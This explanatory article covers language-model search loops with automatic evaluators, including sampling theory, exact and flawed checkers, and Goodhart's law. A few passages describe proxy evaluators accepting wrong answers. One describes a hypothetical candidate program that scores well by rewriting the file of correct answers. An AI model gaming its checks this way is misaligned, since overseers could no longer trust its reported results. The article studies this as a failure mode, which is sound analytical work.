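# Search Loops That Pair a Language Model with an Automatic Evaluator

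## What a model-plus-evaluator loop is, and the limit it is said to remove

A search loop is a program that asks a language model for many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one automatically and keeps the best, usually as the starting point for another round. Google DeepMind has built the best-known examples: AlphaCode, which writes entries for programming contests, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve programs against a numerical score. These systems attract attention because they produce results that the same model does not produce when asked directly. One explanation is that an automatic check frees a system from the limits of its model. If so, those limits should not apply wherever a computer can check the outcome, and models whose individual answers are not good enough could still do a good deal of mathematics and engineering.

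### A loop in miniature

Suppose a programmer wants a fast sorting function. A short script asks a language model for ten different versions, runs each on a few hundred test lists, compares the output with the correct order and records the time. Say one version crashes on an empty list, one drops duplicates and one sorts backwards. The script discards those three and pastes the fastest of the other seven into the next prompt, with its running time and a request for something faster. The model returns ten more versions, and the cycle repeats until the times stop falling or the budget runs out.

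The language model in this example, without the script, is the **base model**. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term in a different sense, for a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions.) The script is the **scaffold**, the ordinary program around a model that prompts it, stores results and runs tools. Engineers also call it a harness or a wrapper. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) defines a scaffold as what manages the state, exposes tools and translates the model's outputs into actions, and defines the system as the model and scaffold together. A scaffold can be very small. The simplest GPT-4 agent in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had one that picked the commands out of the model's text, ran them, added the results to the prompt and asked for the next command.

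The tests and the timer are the **evaluator**, the procedure that scores a candidate. A proof checker, a simulator or a second language model can also serve as the evaluator. The **search loop** is the whole cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting. It counts as one kind of scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed how scaffolds affect the performance of AI agents, use the term to cover taking the best of several samples, as well as memory, tools, planning prompts and self-criticism.

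Evaluators differ in reliability. The programmer's tests cover only a few hundred lists, and a function that fails only on lists with more than ten thousand entries would pass them. The test suite is therefore a **proxy evaluator**, one whose score usually tracks the wanted property but can differ from it. An **exact evaluator** accepts a candidate only if it has the property, as when a proof checker verifies a formal proof that the function sorts every possible list. An evaluator's **false-positive rate** is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.

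**Unaided competence** is what the base model achieves in one answer or a few, with no outside check. Benchmarks often fail to separate it from the performance of the whole system. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, gives the example of an agent that writes mediocre patches (small changes to fix a fault in a program) but samples forty and selects the best. It may outscore an agent that writes strong patches one at a time. Because a single pass rate hides this difference, the survey recommends reporting single-attempt and multi-attempt scores side by side.

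### Generate-and-test before language models

Programs generated and tested candidates long before language models existed. A chess program lists the legal moves, follows each some way ahead, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. Programmers have written such game-tree searches since the 1950s, and their programs eventually beat the strongest human players. The part that proposes moves only applies the rules of the game. All the skill comes from the scoring and the search, so a system can be far better than the component that makes its proposals.

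Chess allows this because the program can list every legal move, but nobody can list every useful computer program. Genetic programming, the older method of searching for programs, instead imitates evolution. It keeps a population of programs, runs each on the task, gives each a fitness score, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the fitter ones. Some copies undergo mutation, a random change, while others swap pieces with one another. These alterations are the method's weak point. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes a naive version that changes code character by character, so that the number of possible changes becomes enormous and hardly any of them are meaningful. Changing one symbol in a program often breaks it, whereas a small change to a number inside a neural network usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Practitioners therefore chose in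 advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which limited what could evolve.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a language model instead of random changes to mutate programs. Their model had learned from edits that programmers saved to public code repositories, each with a short message describing its purpose. Given a file and such a message, it predicts a plausible edit. The evolutionary algorithm is otherwise conventional. It picks a program, attaches one of three generic messages, such as a request for a "small change" to the function, and gets back a mutated program.

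They also tested the language model's mutations outside the loop. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor), and checked whether a single mutation could fix them all. With ordinary random mutation, the chance of success fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The language model, a small one with 300 million parameters, could fix all five in one step. This is a toy problem of a very familiar kind, and it measures only the quality of proposals. It does show that a language model can make several coordinated changes at once, of the sort a person would make.

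Lehman and colleagues claimed that a language model and evolution together can steer towards solutions that neither could come close to alone, a claim now in dispute. In *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) later set out the general scheme, in which prompts to a language model serve as the evolutionary operators.

### Does a scaffold turn a model into an agent?

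Part of the case for loops comes from an argument about what feedback adds to a machine that only answers questions. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best.

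Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out. Part of his reasoning is economic: if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast. His deeper argument is about learning. A dataset of random movements by a robot arm probably contains no successful grip, because gripping an object takes a long and finely adjusted sequence of movements. A system trained only on that dataset therefore has no successful example to learn from, while one that can try its best guess, see what happens and try a variation can learn to grip. Branwen writes that a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", since it offers its best guess from a fixed body of data and stops.

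Branwen had reinforcement learning in mind, in which success changes the system itself, whereas a scaffold usually leaves the base model unchanged. In the sorting example, the only progress is the fastest function so far, which is kept in the prompt. The essay therefore argues strongly that feedback is valuable, but gives weaker support for the claim that a frozen model can use it.

Two writers took up that second point in 2023, after AutoGPT, an open-source program that repeatedly prompts a language model to pursue a goal, became popular. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, compared the language model to a processor, its prompt to working memory, an external database to a disk, and the scaffold to the software. Each call to the model performs one operation on text, and a program can chain these operations to do tasks too large for a single prompt. Millidge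 warned that, unlike a processor's operations, these are unreliable, that long chains of them drift into chaos, and that scaffolds would need something like the error-correcting codes that repair flipped bits in hardware.

Seth Herd, who had studied decision-making in the brain for about twenty years, argued in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* that a language model on its own is like a person who produces excellent language automatically but cannot direct it. In ordinary use, the human provides that direction by setting a goal, writing a prompt, judging the answer and trying again. AutoGPT automates these steps with a script. The user enters a goal, the model splits it into subgoals, the script prompts the model for an action for each, and another call to the model decides whether the subgoal is complete. Herd expected much of this design but conceded that AutoGPT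 often got stuck in loops and had so far "accomplished little of real use".

### The competence bound

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax asks whether language models lack some general capacity to reason and, if so, whether scaffolds could make up for it. Many people had expected AutoGPT and its relative BabyAGI to lead to effective agents, but the results had been "underwhelming". Eggsyntax thought the most likely cause was that the models themselves were bad at planning and at novel problems. The **competence bound** is the general claim that a scaffold cannot raise a system's performance much above what its base model can do.

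Eggsyntax was not very confident in this view. The post also cites Ryan Greenblatt's strong results on the ARC visual puzzles, which he got by giving GPT-4o a Python interpreter. Eggsyntax later moved towards the view that models can reason generally, after a newer model did much better on the planning problems that had seemed to be strong evidence against it. The agents of 2023 ran on much weaker models than today's, so their failure is not conclusive evidence about what scaffolds do in general.

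Measurements across many scaffolds have not settled the question either. Gundlach and colleagues examined 18 models on a public leaderboard of agent benchmarks and found that, at a given price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports the opposite from a comparison by Bandel and colleagues, in which the model explained more than the agent's architecture. These shares depend on what is compared, since including a weak model raises the model's share and including a poor scaffold raises the scaffold's. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on fifty tasks and found up to a fortyfold difference in the text consumed per solved task, while pass rates for the same model stayed within eight percentage points of each other. That pattern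 fits the competence bound fairly well, with the scaffold governing how much text each solved task takes and the model governing how many tasks are solved. But none of these comparisons isolates an evaluator, and Gundlach and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of a scaffold's components with their data.

AutoGPT and the sorting loop differ in their evaluators. AutoGPT asks the model whether it has succeeded, so a model that plans badly may also fail to notice the mistake, and the next step builds on it. Eggsyntax's post cites a calculation by the researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that shows how quickly such errors compound. If each step fails 5% of the time, a 15-step task succeeds with probability 0.95 to the power 15, or about 46%.

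Now suppose an exact evaluator checks every step, and the model gets one more try whenever it fails. If the two tries fail independently, both fail one time in 400, and the chance of completing all 15 steps rises to about 96%. The model is no better than before, but the loop discards wrong steps that AutoGPT would have built on. This takes, on average, less than one extra call over the 15 steps.

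This exposes an ambiguity in the competence bound. "What the base model can do" may mean what it does on a typical attempt, or what it does at least once in ten thousand attempts. Without a check, nobody knows which of the ten thousand answers is the good one. With a fast, exact check, anyone who can run that many attempts can find it. The bound would then fail in the first sense, but it might hold in the second, since filtering can't find a correct answer when every candidate is wrong. A loop that feeds its best candidate back into the prompt might also let the model develop a good partial solution into one it would never write from scratch.

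### What kinds of evidence could decide it

Mathematical theory can predict how quickly the chance of success grows with the number of candidates, and how quickly errors accumulate when the evaluator sometimes accepts wrong candidates. These predictions depend on the theory's assumptions. The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, because answers from one model tend to share mistakes.

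A single demonstration, such as a new mathematical construction that a checker confirms, is enough to prove that something is possible. It doesn't show how many other problems the same system tried and failed to solve, or which part of the system was responsible for the success. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* audited public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and found that the reports left out information readers would need to separate the model's contribution from those of the scaffold and the available outside sources.

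Controlled experiments can apportion that credit by keeping the model fixed and varying the scaffold, or by removing one component to see what the system loses (an ablation). A test of the competence bound has to give the plain model the same budget as the loop; otherwise it may measure only the effect of a larger budget. Even a careful experiment gives evidence only about the tasks and models it tested, and the models change every few months.

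Reports of loops that scored well without doing the task show how selection can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, since people write up the striking cases. Experiments with weaker evaluators bear on how broadly the claim holds that the bound disappears wherever a computer can check the outcome. In some of these experiments, a language model grades its own work, or a learned simulator (a trained model that predicts the results of an action) stands in for the world. In others, the loop rewards novelty and has no fixed target.

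Production records give the best evidence of whether anyone uses the results, which is what most people want to know. An algorithm that runs every day in a data centre has met practical demands that no benchmark tests. However, the company that reports the gain usually built the system, and it seldom says what a few good engineers would have found in the same time.

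## Theory of search with an exact checker

The simplest search loop repeatedly gives a model the same problem, checks each answer with an exact evaluator, and stops when the evaluator accepts one. It carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. Let p be the probability that a single answer to a given problem is correct. Then n independent answers all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If proposing an answer costs c and checking it costs v, the expected total cost is (c + v)/p.

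If p, the chance that a single sample succeeds, is one in a million, then a hundred thousand samples have about a 9.5% chance of producing a success, and a million have about a 63% chance. Reaching 99% takes about 4.6 million samples. Checking can use more computer time than running the model. At one minute per check, a million samples need nearly two years of computer time.

With a fixed prompt, each answer is an independent random draw, and p, the chance that an answer is correct, already reflects the model's habitual mistakes on that problem. Applying one average p to many problems causes errors. Suppose a model solves 10% of a test's problems on the first attempt. Fifty samples per problem will solve about 99.5% of them if its chance is 10% on every problem, but still only 10% if it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others.

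When p is zero, the formula gives zero for every n, so drawing more samples doesn't help. Strictly speaking, this case may never arise. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model which gives every sequence of text some probability will solve every problem if it can sample without limit. But that probability can be extremely small. A model that picked tokens (words or fragments of words) at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 100-token program about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. In a less extreme case, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem from each of the eight Pythia models, a family of small open models, on a set of programming-contest problems, and none was correct. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

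### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that needs no model. It runs every possible program side by side and checks each one's output. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as giving a program of L bits a fraction 1/2ᴸ of the computer's time, so shorter programs get more. The search stops at the first output that passes the check. If a program of L bits finds the answer, the search takes at most 2ᴸ times as long as running that program and checking its output.

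With an exact evaluator and unlimited time, blind enumeration finds any solution that exists, since some program prints it. But the search time includes the factor 2ᴸ, which is about a million billion for a program of only 50 bits. Hutter adds that the method works only if the check is fast, because it has to check so many outputs.

Levin discussed this result in a 2021 talk, published as Levin (2022), *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*. Andrey Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician in this field, had thought the optimality of the search too abstract to be of much interest. Levin notes that every wasted bit in a program's description doubles the search time. He still doubts that the overhead must be enormous, because human brains evolved for jumping about in trees and nevertheless prove theorems. He suspects that people have a built-in method of guessing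 that is efficient and fairly general, though he calls this "just a feeling". It is still unknown whether any search algorithm can have a small overhead on every kind of checkable problem.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory that assigns probabilities to programs by their length, had already been using a similar estimate. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* quotes his account of measuring a problem's difficulty as T/P, where T is the time a successful method takes and P is the probability of that method before the search begins. This has the same form as (c + v)/p. In blind search P depends only on the length of the program, whereas a loop built on a language model gets the probability from the model.

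The base model thus acts as a prior, a set of initial odds over candidates. It affects how long the search takes, while the evaluator determines what counts as a solution. Suppose blind search would find the answer once in 2⁶⁰ tries on average and the model produces it once in 2²⁰. The model then cuts the expected number of tries by a factor of about a trillion, to about a million.

On this theory, the competence bound becomes a bound on the number of calls a search needs. With N calls, plain sampling can expect to find answers that the model gives with probability 1/N or more. It can still find rarer answers in principle, but an answer a thousand times rarer takes, on average, a thousand times as many calls.

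### Scores that reward partial progress

The analysis so far assumes that the evaluator only accepts or rejects finished answers. Suppose a solution consists of six steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.1. Blind sampling then needs about a million complete attempts to find a solution. If the evaluator can instead check each step, and the loop keeps the correct ones, each step takes about ten tries and the whole solution takes about 60.

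Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that checking partial strings can greatly reduce the number of calls to the generator. In their example, the generator writes a string of D symbols, each a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. If the evaluator sees only whole strings, the search needs 2ᴰ × D calls on average. What they call a process verifier, which reports after every symbol whether an acceptable ending is still possible, reduces the average to 2D. For 20 symbols, the averages are about 21 million calls and 40 calls.

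This large gain depends on strong assumptions. Each correct step must raise the score, the search must never need to undo a step that raised it, and the model must have a realistic chance of producing every step. Staging replaces a product of small probabilities with a sum of waiting times, so the hardest step largely determines the total. If five of the six steps have probability 0.1 and the sixth has probability one in a million, the search again needs about a million tries on average.

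The advantage disappears when the score doesn't rise along the path. If a lock doesn't click when a dial is correct, five correct dials score the same as none. A misleading score can be worse. Suppose the task is to choose from weights of 99, 60 and 40 so that they add up to exactly 100, and the score is the distance from 100. A loop that always takes the best-scoring next step picks 99 first and gets stuck there. The solution is 60 and 40, but either one scores far worse than 99 as a first choice.

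Botta and colleagues use this kind of problem, known as the knapsack problem, to show that a problem can be hard to solve even when its answers are easy to check. Adding up a proposed selection takes almost no time, and in their construction the generator gives every possible selection some probability. Finding a correct selection is still NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. A perfect process verifier would be as hard to build as a solver, because deciding whether the remaining weights can make up the remaining total is also a knapsack problem.

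Practical loops have to rely on cruder signals, such as the number of tests a program passes. Botta and colleagues trained an imperfect process verifier for a model that writes test cases for Python functions, and let the generator erase its last few tokens when the verifier rejected the partial output. This was more accurate and took less computation than simpler sampling methods. Erasing tokens also relaxes the assumption that the loop never has to undo a step.

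Someone must also design the partial score. Ray Solomonoff proposed guiding a search with a "training sequence" of problems, each a short step beyond the last. Grace Solomonoff reports that Alex Solomonoff replied that this teaches a search what the trainer already knows, and asked how it would learn things that nobody knows. The same question applies to an open mathematical problem, where the people who write the score do not know the path to a solution. Trials across many mathematical problems give the best evidence of how often a useful score exists anyway.

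### Why the share of solved problems follows a power law

The sampling formula applies to one problem, but most experiments report **coverage**, the share of a set of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Brown and colleagues measured it on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt each. On contest programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

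Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on a set of maths problems with 10,000 samples per problem. The evaluator compared only the final answer with an answer key, and many of the answers are short numbers, so much of the rise may be lucky guessing. The software tests are also only proxy evaluators.

Coverage rose with the number of samples per problem, k, roughly following the curve exp(akᵇ), where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. The fit was one of the poorest for formal proofs, the only one of the five tasks with a proof checker. When coverage is high, the curve implies that the unsolved share of problems shrinks as a power of k. This is odd because, under the sampling formula, the chance of failing any single problem shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

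Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the discrepancy. They re-examined the Pythia samples on 128 maths problems and confirmed that failure fell exponentially on each problem. Average failure falls more slowly because p varies across problems. Easy problems are solved almost at once, and after many samples almost all the unsolved problems have a tiny p.

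Suppose that p, the chance that one sample solves a given problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average share still unsolved after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine samples and 1% after 99. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the unsolved share falls as a power law with exponent b when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p to the power b − 1, and, under mild conditions, only then. A smaller b means that more problems have p near 0. With b = 1, ten times as many samples cut the unsolved share to a tenth, while with b = 0.3 they only halve it.

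This result means that the gains from sampling depend closely on the base model, because its chance of solving each problem determines the whole curve. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family gave curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, when they plotted coverage against the number of samples on a logarithmic scale. A better model therefore reached the same coverage with fewer samples, by a roughly constant factor.

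That makes it possible to replace a better model with more samples from a weaker one, sometimes for less money. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault by the cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for a total of $10.80 at 2024 prices. One attempt per fault by GPT-4o, in the same scaffold, solved 24% for $39.

Extrapolating such curves is risky. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the curves for some problem sets need not follow a power law, and that even when they do, a fit to a few samples can miss the eventual trend. Early successes come mostly from easy problems, while the later part of the curve depends on hard problems that may not yet have been solved once. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p directly and draw more samples on the problems that look hardest. Their predictions,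 tested against 10,000 real samples per problem, were generally more accurate than those of earlier methods.

They assume that p stays fixed across attempts. As they note, this excludes methods that repair code in response to error messages. It also excludes any loop that puts its best candidate back into the prompt, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do. For those loops, the coverage curves give a baseline, and feedback could make actual coverage higher or lower.

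### Is "verifier's law" a law?

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made a much broader claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The asymmetry is that some tasks are far easier to check than to do, as with a sudoku. His law has two parts: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He lists five properties that help:

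- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks quality closely;
- the score can rank solutions, beyond marking them right or wrong.

Wei acknowledges that checking an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

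An answer key, however, exists only for problems that somebody has already solved. *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that can be checked on their own, such as a coding task that comes with its tests, from sets of problems whose answers can be checked only with privileged information. Both kinds can be used for training, which changes the model and may raise p on new problems, but a search on an unsolved problem needs one that can be checked on its own. Wei's law is mainly about training, though he also treats AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check and expects any solvable problem with all five properties to be solved within a few years.

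RSA encryption is a counterexample. It relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that checking a solution takes a split second while finding one is practically impossible, and that the security of the internet depends on this difference. A guess close to one of the primes scores no better than a distant one, so the search gets no partial credit. Factoring therefore has the first four of Wei's properties but lacks the fifth.

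The law still fails with the fifth added. For example, a computer can rank any two routes through a thousand cities by length instantly, without noise and in parallel. Programs quickly find routes close to the shortest, but nobody knows a method that reliably finds the shortest in reasonable time on every map.

Wei could answer that such tasks are not "possible to solve" in his sense. If "possible" means that a solution exists, factoring refutes the law. If it means that a practical method exists, the law is little more than a forecast that AI will eventually find such methods, which does not follow from easy checking. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to check. But Wei says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.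 The law is best read as a tendency. Fast, exact checking makes progress more likely, by an amount that depends on the model's odds of proposing a solution and on whether the score rises with partial progress.

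## Theory of search with a flawed checker

Most evaluators accept some wrong answers. As before, p is the chance that a single sample is right. The evaluator accepts a right answer with probability s, and its false-positive rate is f. Among n samples, about nps are right and pass, while about nf(1 − p) are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore ps / (ps + f(1 − p)), which does not depend on n.

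Suppose a language model's answers are right with probability p = 0.0001, and the evaluator accepts every right answer (s = 1) and one in 1,000 wrong answers (f = 0.001). Among 10,000 samples, it accepts about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share, since a million samples yield about 100 right answers and 1,000 accepted wrong ones. A loop that stops at the first acceptance runs for about 900 samples on average and returns a wrong answer ten times in eleven.

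The evaluator multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f, here 1,000. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and end at about 1 to 10. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 90,000. The evaluator has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer. With a flawed evaluator, the base model's competence therefore affects how far the result can be trusted as well as how long the search takes. A larger search budget doesn't make the result more trustworthy.

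A second evaluator can make accepted answers much more reliable. Suppose it also accepts one wrong candidate in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of the first evaluator's. A wrong candidate then passes both one time in a million, and 99% of the answers that pass both are right. If the second evaluator rejects half of the right answers, the search takes twice as long, but 98% of the answers that pass both are still right.

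Independence is a strong assumption because it requires the second evaluator to reject 999 in 1,000 of the wrong candidates that the first accepted. Two test suites by the same programmer are likely to omit the same unusual inputs, and the wrong candidates that pass the first suite fail only on inputs it omits. If the second suite accepts half of these wrong candidates, the share of right answers rises from 9% to only 17%.

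### Resampling until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, apply this reasoning to the hope that a weak model can match a strong one by trying until an answer passes. With unlimited attempts, the weak model's accuracy on a task equals the share of its passing answers that are right. Suppose 10% of its answers are right, and the tests accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is then at most 53%. A model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt is still more accurate, however many times the weak model tries.

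The argument was tested on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. The tests supplied with the exercises served as the evaluator, and far more extensive suites from later versions of both sets were used to judge whether solutions were actually correct. Weaker models' passing answers were wrong more often, and some models could not have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy with any number of samples. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

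The formula alone explains part of this pattern, since a lower p reduces the share of passing answers that are right even if every model's wrong answers pass the tests equally often. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models also understand the exercises less well, but accuracy among passing answers can't separate the two explanations. Poor tests on some exercises caused much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises, less than 90% of the passing answers were right.

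Stroebl and colleagues also found that answers accepted on later attempts are less likely to be right, even though every attempt is a fresh draw. They illustrate this with a simple calculation based on figures observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Llama is right 87% of the time on easy exercises, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The calculation shows that 84% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. Accuracy falls because later acceptances come mainly from the hard exercises, and this same spread of difficulty produces the power-law curves.

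Unlimited retries would raise the share of exercises with a right accepted answer from 56% to 72%, and the share with a wrong accepted answer from 11% to 28%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one. If they are equal, the loop should stop after two attempts. If wrong answers do no harm, more attempts keep helping. In tests on real samples, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. For some model families, false positives rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

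This analysis assumes that the tests are fixed and never reject a right answer, and that the model gets no feedback between attempts. The ceiling exists because the tests accept some wrong answers, so it disappears with a proof checker.

### Graded scores with ordinary noise

Many loops rank candidates by a numerical score. Suppose this score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

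The highest-scoring of the 1,000 candidates has an expected true quality of about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are independent and normal, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the variance of quality and divided by the sum of the two variances, with everything measured from the average. Here the variances are equal, so the expected quality is half the winning score. An exact evaluator would have found a candidate of quality 3.24 among the same 1,000.

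More search still helps in this model. The best of a million candidates has an expected score of about 6.9 and an expected quality of about 3.4. Expected quality never falls as the score rises, because a higher score is evidence of higher quality. When Gao and colleagues optimised against real scoring models, true quality rose at first and then fell, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail in practice.

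### Errors with heavy tails

The shape of the checker's error distribution matters as much as the size of the errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while returns on financial assets are a standard example of heavy tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a search that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold, and they raise the threshold without limit. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted candidates also rises without limit. If the error is independent but heavy-tailed, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality falls back to the average of all candidates. An enormous score is then almost always the sum of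 an enormous error and an ordinary quality. (Both proofs need tail conditions slightly stricter than "light" and "heavy".)

A crude example is a simulator with a bug that gives one candidate in 10,000 a score of 1,000 regardless of its quality, while the others score as in the normal example. In a search of 1,000 candidates, there is about a 9.5% chance that the bug produced the top score, so selection still mostly works. In a search of 100,000, the bug almost certainly produced the top score, so the selected candidate's expected quality is that of one chosen at random, and the gains from the smaller search are lost.

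Light tails alone do not guarantee success. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. The evaluator scores candidates exactly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come from mediocre candidates with large errors, because an error of 6 is much more common than a true quality of 6. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the candidates that pass goes back to zero.

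Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. But they suspect that the errors of such models are not independent of quality, and think this may explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

### The varieties of Goodhart's law

These results are instances of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which optimizing the measure too far does not help the real goal, from a strong version, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which version applies.

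*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds. The loss in the normal example is regressional, because selecting for a noisy score also selects for noise. In the sorting loop described earlier, the fastest recorded time probably belongs to a function that ran when the computer was less busy than usual. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' rule to discount the score. If every score is equally noisy, however, the discount leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate wins. Discounting gives a better estimate of the winner's quality, but timing the leading candidates again could produce a better winner.

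In extremal Goodhart, selection moves candidates into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds, as happened with the simulator bug. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. A sorting function tuned on lists of a hundred entries may perform very badly on lists of a million. *Embedded Agency* warns that such a change can come with little notice, so good results at moderate search pressure are weak evidence of good results at high pressure.

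Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure directly instead of through the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering the records. A candidate program in the sorting loop would do the same if it rewrote the file of correct answers. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. The usual story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat with caution, is that officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A search loop can exploit a bad score without such an agent, because selection keeps whatever scores well.

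### Measuring how hard a loop selects

These effects depend on search pressure, which researchers often measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the loop's output distribution and the base model's. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the loop is than the base model to return a given output, then average over the outputs the loop returns. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same.

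The usual formula for the pressure from taking the best of n samples is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The derivation replaces each output by its rank u, the share of the base model's outputs that score below it. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of n has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density is log n − (n − 1)/n. The pressure is about 0.6 for the best of 4, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. It grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in samples once n is large.

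The derivation assumes that no two samples are the same and no two outputs have the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, if the model can answer only "heads" or "tails", with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to repeat itself, as with long programs.

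The calculation is simpler for a pass/fail evaluator. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that sampling until an output falls in a given subset gives a divergence of minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. The evaluator at the start of this section accepts about 11 samples in 10,000, so its pressure is 6.8 however long the loop is allowed to run.

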